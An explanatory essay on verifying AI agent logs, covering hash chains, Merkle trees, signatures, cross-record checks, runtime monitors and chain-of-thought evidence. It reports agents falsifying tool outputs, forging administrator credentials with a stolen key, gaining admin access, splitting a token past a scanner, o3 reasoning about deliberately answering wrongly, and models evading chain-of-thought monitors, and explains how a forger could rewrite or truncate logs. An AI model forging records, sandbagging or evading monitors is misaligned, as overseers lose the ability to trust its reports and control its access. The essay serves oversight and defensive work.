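Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a record detectable. The simplest version is a hash chain. With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing one character of a record produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash. For four records, with H as the hash function:

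| Record | How the log computes its hash | Original hash | Hash after someone changes record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the version number | h₁ = H(record 1) | 5b0c | 5b0c |
| 2. Run the install command | h₂ = H(h₁, record 2) | e91a | 37d4 |
| 3. Run the tests | h₃ = H(h₂, record 3) | 40f7 | c2b8 |
| 4. Final message | h₄ = H(h₃, record 4) | 8d63 | 19ae |

The hashes here are made up and shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters. Suppose someone changes record 2 to hide which release the package manager installed. Records 3 and 4 stay the same, but their hashes change, because h₃ depends on h₂ and h₄ depends on h₃. If the forger leaves the old hashes in the log, anyone who recomputes them will find a mismatch at record 2. If the forger replaces the last three hashes with recomputed ones, the log will be consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of the original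 hash 8d63 could tell that it had changed.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes records 3 and 4, the log ends with e91a, and the two remaining hashes are both correct. Nothing in the log shows that it was ever longer, so an auditor again needs an outside copy of 8d63 to notice the deletion.

A harness could therefore send its latest hash every minute to a system that neither the agent nor the operator controls. Each hash is only 32 bytes and doesn't disclose the transcript, so an organisation could give it to an outsider without revealing what its agents did. A forger could still rewrite or delete anything recorded since the last hash was sent, which is up to 12 actions for an agent that acts every five seconds. The outside copy also helps detect accidental losses at the end of a session, which sequence numbers can't reveal.

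### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when the log is long. To show that one record belongs to the chain behind the latest hash, the log's keeper has to supply everything after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the example of a log with 80 million events, where this might take 800 MB for a randomly chosen event. Their prototype needed 3 KB, because it used a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs:

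| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Bottom | a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4) |
| Middle | ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d) |
| Top | root = H(ab, cd) |

An auditor who has saved the root can check record 2 without access to the other three records. The keeper supplies record 2 and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, a and cd. The auditor hashes record 2 to get b, combines a and b to get ab, and combines ab and cd. If the result matches the saved root, record 2 was in the log in exactly this form. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with about a million records has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

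A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had two records, so the saved value is ab. Now the log has four, and the keeper supplies the current root and cd. The auditor combines ab and cd and checks that the result is the current root. If someone had changed or removed record 1 or 2 in the meantime, the keeper couldn't find a value for cd that worked. The same method works for logs of other sizes, with a few more hashes.

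This would be useful to a customer whose records are held by a monitoring company. If the customer saves the root each night, the company can later prove that the log still contains everything it contained that night. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, because Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and a busy server running many agents might produce 100 spans a second.

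The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after attackers obtained fraudulent certificates for well-known websites. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. The companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A store for agent records could also return a signed receipt for each record, which would make it hard for the store's operator to deny later that the record had arrived.

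A dishonest keeper could still maintain two trees, showing one to the customer and the other to a court. Each tree would pass every check, so the customer and the court would have to compare roots to discover the deception. Certificate Transparency has the same weakness and also depends on different parties comparing what they have received from the logs.

An organisation can delete personal data on schedule and still detect tampering. It can delete a transcript after 30 days and keep only its hash, and the rest of the tree will still verify. Someone could recover a short text by hashing guesses, so the organisation should add a random value to each record before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that the keeper deleted only the events it was supposed to delete.

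### Signatures and trusted hardware

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash can't show who made a record. To show this, the recorder can add a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record hasn't changed and that someone with the private key signed it.

The agents on the message board began signing messages on their own after one of them accidentally impersonated another. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. Wijk and colleagues note that these signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but there was no earlier proof of who had posted the key. They also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

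A signature can't be trusted once someone else has the signing key. According to OpenAI, agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials, then made their own credentials, which the service accepted. An agent could similarly sign false records if the harness keeps its signing key where the agent can read it.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to limit which records an intruder can falsify, by changing the key after every record. The machine computes each new key from the old one with a function that nobody can reverse, then erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at record 3 can forge record 3 and everything after it, but can't change records 1 and 2 without an auditor noticing. The auditor needs the first key, so a separate, trusted machine has to store it.

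Another option is to keep the key in hardware that even the machine's administrator can't normally read. Some processors can run a program in protected memory and prove to an outsider which program is running, a process called remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published logging program. If the hashes match, the outsider can accept records that the program signs without trusting the operator.

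The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. Attestation also can't show that the program is free of bugs. On 26 June, an agent sent OpenAI's package service a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature, and a serious bug caused the service to return a valid credential. Attestation would have correctly identified the software without revealing the bug.

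Some recent research applies these methods to agents. Akidau and colleagues cite VET, which produces agent execution traces that others can verify cryptographically, and Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated workflows, which cryptographically check each operation as it passes between components. The design by Akidau and colleagues relies on trusted gateways instead. Gateways run by the operator are enough if the customer distrusts only the agent, but a customer who suspects the operator needs proof that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

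For the dependency update, a verifiable trace could show that the model requested the install command and that the text of the request hadn't changed since. It would not show the upload of the keys unless a recorder had captured it.

### Why a sealed record can still be false

All of these methods protect a record only after it has been hashed or signed. If one of the falsified tool outputs from the Hugging Face incident had gone into a Merkle tree, its inclusion proof would still have verified. A signature from an uncompromised harness would also have been valid, since the harness would have signed the output it received.

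Sealing records sooner is worthwhile because it leaves less time for anyone to change them. But it doesn't help if an output is already false when it reaches the harness. Detecting that requires other evidence about the same event.

### Checking one record against another

Suppose the harness's log shows that the project's tests passed, although no test ever ran. The operating system's records could contradict the log, because they would contain no sign of the test program starting. The provider and the gateway would both have the same false output as the harness, but their copies wouldn't corroborate the log because they came from the harness.

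| False entry in the harness's log | Record that could contradict it | When that record would fail too |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | The operating system's list of programs that ran | The agent has administrator rights on the machine |
| The agent changed nothing in the database | The database's own log | The database doesn't log that kind of change, or the agent can edit its log |
| The agent contacted only approved addresses | Network flow records from a firewall | The upload went through an approved service |

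The same approach might have exposed the falsified tool calls at OpenAI, but only with a recorder that the agents could not easily interfere with. By 9 July, agents had administrator access to the virtual machine that ran their containers, so they could have interfered with a recorder inside that machine. A recorder on the physical host, or one that captured network traffic from outside the virtual machine, would have been harder for them to reach.

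Records from separate organisations are especially useful because they can be checked against each other. The stolen credentials that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach appeared in both companies' records. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents stored files. Agents had broken into both companies' systems, so they could perhaps have altered records at each. But making the two sets of records agree on all three details would be very hard, and the agents had no apparent reason to try.

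The METR and Redwood investigators used two sets of records from within OpenAI to check whether their transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found an agent that had probably or certainly written the message, or a script that had probably sent it. They couldn't trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in 100 gives a best estimate of 99%, but it is also compatible with a true figure as low as about 95%.

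This check has two weaknesses, both because the two sets of records aren't independent. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the message board, so sampling messages from the board reveals little about agents that communicated only in other ways. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the service that stored it, so the investigators couldn't have sampled any message that an agent had already deleted. They saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy.

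A weakness shared by two recorders can greatly increase the chance that both produce a false record of the same event. Suppose each recorder has a 1% chance of producing a false record of an important event. If the failures are independent, both records will be false once in 10,000 such events. If half of each recorder's failures happen because an intruder has taken over an administrator account that controls both, both records will be false about once in 200 events, which is 50 times as often.

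An organisation could store the harness's log and the network records in separate cloud accounts, with different administrators and no credential that opens both. It should also check whether the accounts share a login system, because an intruder who controls that system can get into both.

When two records disagree, the more reliable one is usually the one the agent had less opportunity to influence. An analyst should rule out innocent explanations before accusing anyone of falsifying a record. The harness may have recorded a request that never reached the database because the network failed, or the two clocks may differ enough that the analyst compares the wrong events.

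## Which claims about a run its records can settle

Even if every record of a run is true, some claims about the run remain open. A true record of an upload proves that the upload happened, but a complete record of everything an agent has done doesn't prove that it will do the same tomorrow. Here are six kinds of claim, roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Claim | Example from the dependency update | What would settle it |
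|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | The install script opened the key file | One true record of the event |
| An event did not occur | No other program opened the key file | A recorder that would have captured any such event, working throughout the run |
| The agent kept a rule | The agent never edited the tests | Depends on the form of the rule |
| The agent completed the task | The project works with the new release | A check of the project itself, and agreement on what "works" means |
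| The agent meant to do what it did | The agent did not intend the upload | No single record; several kinds of evidence can make one answer likely |
| The agent will behave likewise next time | The next update will go the same way | Nothing in past records alone |

### Events that happened and events that didn't

One record is enough to prove an event, provided the claim covers only what the recorder observed. For example, the operating system's record of a connection proves that the machine contacted an outside host, but not that the data it sent included secret keys, although a read of a key file just before the connection makes that likely.

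Rare, obvious events are fairly easy to deal with because a person can quickly confirm or dismiss each suspected case. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for coding agents that deleted a database. The search should aim to miss as few cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

To show that an event did not happen, an analyst has to know that the recorder would have captured it. The harness's trace of the dependency update contains no upload, although one happened. If the operating system's records contained no upload, that would be much better evidence, as long as none of those records were missing.

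### What zero findings show

An organisation usually wants to know about absence across many runs, not just one. Suppose its monitor has examined n runs and found no bad ones. Let p be the underlying rate of bad runs, and s the chance that the monitor catches a bad run. Each run then leads to a finding with probability ps. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding nothing is:

(1 − ps)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nps)

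The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when nps = ln 20, which is about 3, so:

p ≤ 3 ÷ (ns)

With ten million runs and s = 0.5, the bound on the underlying rate is 3 ÷ 5,000,000, or six bad runs per ten million. The bound on the number of bad runs among the ten million that took place is slightly lower. Five bad runs would all have escaped detection with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the organisation can rule out five or more bad runs at that confidence level, but not four.

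The bound is only as good as the value of s:

| Sensitivity s | Upper bound per ten million runs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0 | None |

A set of runs with no findings isn't enough to estimate s, the share of bad runs a monitor catches, because a perfect monitor watching harmless agents and a useless monitor watching harmful ones would both produce that result. Testers can estimate s by planting bad runs and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 20 out of 20, s is at least 86% with 95% confidence, but only for runs like the planted ones.

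Human reviewers also affect s if they have to confirm what the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 70% of bad runs and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, s is 49%.

An average can also hide the fact that the monitor never catches some kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose s is 0.5 because the monitor always catches half the kinds and never catches the rest. Finding nothing in ten million runs would then be excellent evidence about the kinds it catches, but no evidence about the others.

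The other assumption, that runs are independent, is hardly ever true. Agents often share a model, a system prompt and software packages, and those in the Hugging Face incident also shared techniques. If the ten million runs come from 1,000 projects with 10,000 runs each, and something in a project's setup makes the agent misbehave either in all of its runs or in none, the organisation has made only 1,000 independent observations. Even if the monitor is certain to detect a bad project over 10,000 runs, the bound is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3% of projects. That is 30,000 bad runs per ten million, compared with six under independence. If a single disguise works against the monitor throughout a project, s goes back to 0.5 and the bound doubles to 60,000.

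OpenAI doesn't have a reliable value for s, so the formula can't yet give a bound for its tens of millions of runs with no case of the highest severity.

### "Never", "eventually" and "until"

Whether a trace can settle a rule depends on the form of the rule. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew the basic distinction in 1977, between two types of property that a program's execution can have, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave formal definitions of both. A safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens, while a liveness property means that some "good thing" eventually does. (Safety here is a technical term, and a safety property can be about something quite harmless.)

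Their definitions are about what a finite part of an execution can rule out:

- **Safety:** if an execution breaks the rule, there is a point in it after which no continuation could repair the damage.
- **Liveness:** however an execution has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the rule.

"The agent never pushes to the main branch" is a safety property. A single push refutes it, and the log records when that happened. "The agent eventually deletes its temporary files" is a liveness property. The log of an unfinished run cannot refute it, because the agent might still delete them. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no deployment until a person approves, and a person does approve" combines the safety requirement that deployment not come before approval with the liveness requirement that a person eventually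 approves.

Giving a promise a deadline makes it possible to show from a log that the promise was broken. For example, "The agent deletes its temporary files within an hour" is false if the files are still there after an hour. It therefore helps to give every promise in a monitor's rules a deadline, even a generous one.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart argue in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The verdict is true if the rule holds however the run continues, false if the rule fails however the run continues, and inconclusive otherwise. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a rule that the run has not yet broken from one that it can no longer break.

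The verdict on the rule "no deployment until the tests have passed" is inconclusive until one of those events happens. It becomes permanently false if the agent deploys first and permanently true if the tests pass first. The agent could therefore pass the tests once, edit the code and deploy it untested without breaking the rule. The intended rule was probably "after every edit, no deployment until the tests have passed again", which can never become permanently true while the agent can still edit the code.

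While a run continues, a "never" rule can therefore be false or inconclusive but not true, and an "eventually" rule can be true or inconclusive but not false. Some rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", stay inconclusive throughout the run, because an unanswered request may still get an answer and an answered one may be followed by another that never does.

Agent runs do end, however, which makes promises about a single run easier to judge. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts for finite traces: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. For example, a rule might require an agent to delete any temporary account it creates. The rule is currently satisfied at the start, currently violated once the agent creates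 an account, and currently satisfied again after the deletion. If the run ends with the account still there, the current violation becomes the final verdict. This helps only with promises that should be fulfilled during the run. If a different agent is supposed to delete the account the next day, the first run's log ends too early to show whether that happened.

A monitor can sometimes detect that a run can no longer satisfy a rule. In one of the paper's examples, a number must rise at every step and eventually equal 2. If it goes from 0 to 3, the rule is permanently violated. A monitor that checked only the steps so far would report just that the number hasn't equaled 2 yet. No algorithm can detect such violations for every rule that involves arithmetic. The paper's method rewrites the rule after each event into whatever remains to be checked. On rules without arithmetic, it handled 18%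 more test problems than the standard method, which builds the whole monitor in advance, but the standard method was about twice as fast on problems that both could handle.

### Language models as labellers

All of this assumes that a program can recognise the events in a rule. A log might have a field for "deployed", but it won't have one for "warned the customer about the fee". In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (May 2026), Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith proposed having a language model label each step with simple facts and a program called TRAC apply the rule to those labels.

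Suppose the rule is that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. The rule stays the same until an invoice arrives, when TRAC rewrites it as "pay this invoice eventually, and pay every later one". Once the invoice is paid, the rule returns to its original form. TRAC's task is no harder if payment comes a thousand steps later instead of one. At any point, a person can also read what remains of the rule and the steps that changed it.

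The paper proves that TRAC never wrongly reports a rule as violated or satisfied if the labels are perfect, meaning both correct and complete. For the dependency update, labels based on the harness's trace would omit the upload, so a rule against sending keys to outsiders would appear unbroken.

The experiments compared TRAC with language models that read the log and judged directly whether agents had followed the rules. In three simulated environments, agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and measured temperatures while trying to follow rules about the order of events. TRAC with a small labelling model matched or beat much larger judge models. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably improve their judgments, so their errors probably came mainly from reasoning about order and timing rather than from recognising events.

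In a second experiment, models had to determine from invented logs of random events whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at larger gaps they did little better than guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the rule was more complex.

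Two things limit the comparison. The correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. This scoring is fair if the formula is exactly what the organisation wants to check, but it does not test for the risk of writing the wrong formula, as in the deployment example. In the second experiment, the models had no tools. A judge that could write a short script to search the log would probably have done much better at finding B after A.

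The division of labour also works for finished runs. Any program that can check a rule step by step can audit an old log by reading it from the start, so an organisation could write one set of rules for both live monitoring and later audits.

### Properties that no single run can show

Some rules concern a whole set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts two security policies. The first forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read a file. The log of one run can show whether that run broke the policy. The second requires that a system's possible outputs not depend on a secret. If a system outputs 1, that output may have been fixed, random or a copy of a secret bit, and the run's log can look the same in all three cases.

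The same problem comes up with agents that handle confidential data. Suppose a customer service agent can look up each customer's private risk score but must not reveal it. If it offers one customer a discount, the offer may have depended on the score even though the score doesn't appear in the transcript and nothing there looks wrong. To find out, someone would have to repeat the conversation, changing only the score.

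Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the tester needs many runs to detect a leak. If the agent always gave the same response to the same input, two runs that differed only in the score would prove a leak if their responses differed. Suppose the agent offers the discount in 30% of conversations when the score is low and in 10% when it is high. If the two scores are equally common, a customer who receives an offer has a 75% chance of having a low score (0.3 ÷ 0.4), so anyone who learns of the offer learns something about the score.

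Ordinary telemetry rarely contains such pairs of runs, since real customers differ in many ways at once. The organisation has to create the pairs with dummy data. It has to do the same to check a rule that an agent ranking job applicants must ignore their sex.

Averages are also properties of sets of runs. As Clarkson and Schneider point out, a system's mean response time over all its runs can be below one second even if some runs are much slower. The response time of a single run is therefore not enough to refute or support a claim about the mean.

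### Why a successful tool result doesn't prove completion

In the dependency update, the agent reports that the library is up to date and the tests pass. A tool result with no error may seem to confirm this, but it usually confirms something narrower:

| Tool result | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test command, with its output piped into a program that shows the last 20 lines, returns exit code 0 | By default, that the program showing the lines finished without an error | The tests failed |
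| A database accepts an update | The command was valid | It matched no rows, so nothing changed |
| A mail server accepts a message | The message is in a queue | It never reaches the recipient |

The output text would often reveal the first two problems, but a monitor that receives only metadata would have only the record of success. A result can also become out of date. If the agent edited a file after running the tests, the result describes the project as it was before the edit.

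A direct check examines the system that the agent was supposed to change. For the dependency update, a separate program could download a fresh copy of the project, look up the installed version and run the tests. For the database, it would read the row. This kind of check doesn't rely on the agent's choice of command, and it can find mistakes even when every step appeared to succeed.

The check needs a correct description of the intended state, though, and writing one is difficult. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and edits a booking database. In 25 of its 50 tasks, they found faults that could make a correct agent fail. In nine of these, the expected actions contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

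A state check also covers only what somebody thought to check. In the dependency update, the version check and the tests in the fresh copy would pass even though a stranger had the keys.

### The argument that evaluations need log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue from cases like these that nobody should trust a test of an agent without analysing the agent's logs. A test score supports a decision to use an agent only if the score reflects ability, the ability carries over to real work, and the agent is safe to use. A pass or fail can't confirm any of these. An agent may have passed because it found the answer online, or failed because a tool was missing. It may also have done something dangerous while passing.

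Their study of τ-Bench covered 13 models. After they excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average rate at which models succeeded on all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The figures imply a rate of only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, which were half the total, so removing them roughly doubled the average. That correction is legitimate if the tasks really were faulty, and the researchers checked each one by hand. But they began by looking for tasks with very low success rates, a method that works well for finding tasks that wrongly fail agents but can easily miss tasks that wrongly pass them.

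The logs also revealed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores. On 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people should simply build better tests. The paper replies that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the history of such shortcuts supports this claim.

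The second objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They reply that a test is meant to predict later behaviour, and a shortcut may not work outside the test. This reply doesn't apply to monitoring real work, where the goal is the outcome itself. The better answer there is that harmful steps along the way are outcomes too, even if they affect someone other than the person who set the task.

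The third objection is that log analysis depends on language models as judges, which brings back the same problems at greater expense. The researchers reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is far easier than carrying out a task of thousands of steps, and that reading logs costs less than running more tests. This seems to be their weakest reply, because Alamdari and colleagues found that models struggle with this kind of reading when the events are far apart and the rule is complex. Monitors also miss more in long transcripts.

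The word "necessary" is also a little too strong. If an agent's task is to write a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm the result without anyone knowing how the agent produced it. Some of the researchers also work for organisations that make log analysis tools, including Transluce, whose tool they used. Their argument is still persuasive for most agent work, where no program can check the result this way and side effects matter.

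### Chain of thought as evidence of intention

Recorders do not capture an agent's intentions. The practical question is whether the agent was pursuing a result or only happened to cause it, because an agent pursuing it would probably try another route if someone blocked the first.

The chain of thought is often the best evidence available. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions to avoid a penalty for doing too well. An examiner who saw only the answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at physics. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Because a model may consider an action and not take it, an analyst has to compare the reasoning with what the agent did next.

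Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because a model may leave out something that influenced it. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, researchers put hints in questions, and models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model could also, in principle, write innocent-looking reasoning on purpose.

In March 2026, there was some evidence that models couldn't control their written reasoning well. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and that the models mostly failed. That month, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's monitor used the same weakness to argue that a model planning to evade the monitor would probably reveal its plan.

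That argument is now weaker. According to Forkast, OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Forkast describes this as an improvement, and it may be one for developers who want reasoning in a particular format, but it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

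OpenAI also measures monitorability directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's definition of the term as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The tests cover ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, in which OpenAI tries to get the model to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, including significantly lower results than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

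OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It said this finding rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI had also seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These findings are reassuring about Astra's current behaviour, but they don't restore the value of its reasoning as evidence, because the finding that Astra misbehaves less often depends partly on being able to notice misbehaviour.

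The cause of the decrease is less clear. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal computation through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more work between written words. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

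Lower monitorability can make clean reasoning much weaker evidence that an agent caused damage by accident. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the damage was deliberate, then finds that the agent's reasoning is clean, as it always would be after an accident. If deliberate damage leaves a trace in the reasoning 80% of the time, the chance that the agent acted deliberately falls to 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2). If it leaves a trace 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 38% (0.6 ÷ 1.6).

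Investigators who can run the model can also change the situation and repeat the run. The agent that split an authentication token into two fragments said it was doing so to get past a scanner. If it usually left the token whole in runs without the scanner, that would support its stated reason without relying on its reasoning text. Investigators could use the same method on a model whose reasoning they couldn't read.

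The install script is the best evidence of the agent's innocence in the dependency update. It fully explains the upload, and the agent neither wrote the script nor had any apparent reason to know what was in it.

### What past runs show about the next one

The bound from zero findings applies to future runs only if they resemble the past ones. A new model, a different prompt or an extra permission can change what an agent does, and an organisation may change all three in a month. Even with the same agent, the next task may be the first to contain whatever triggers the behaviour.

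Restricting an agent can also introduce a leak that its past logs wouldn't reveal. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A later version always outputs the secret bit. It does nothing that the old version couldn't do, so it still obeys any rule about single runs that the old version obeyed, but every output now reveals the secret. An organisation that narrows its agent's options therefore has to repeat its tests for leaks.

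Predictions over a few steps are more realistic. Alamdari and colleagues built a version of TRAC that has the model generate several possible next steps, checks each against the rules, and estimates the risk as the share that break a rule. In their experiments, this version looked three steps ahead. If the risk was too high, it chose a safer output, reminded the agent of the rule or handed the step to a more cautious copy of the model. For every model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced violations without significantly reducing task performance. This is a lenient standard, because an organisation would have to find out which of the three works for its own agent.

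This method has to hold the agent's next step while it samples, so it is an inline check. It also finds common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. With ten samples, it would miss a 1% risk about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). In the dependency update, it would have generated ordinary install commands, because the danger was in the release and not in anything the model was likely to write.
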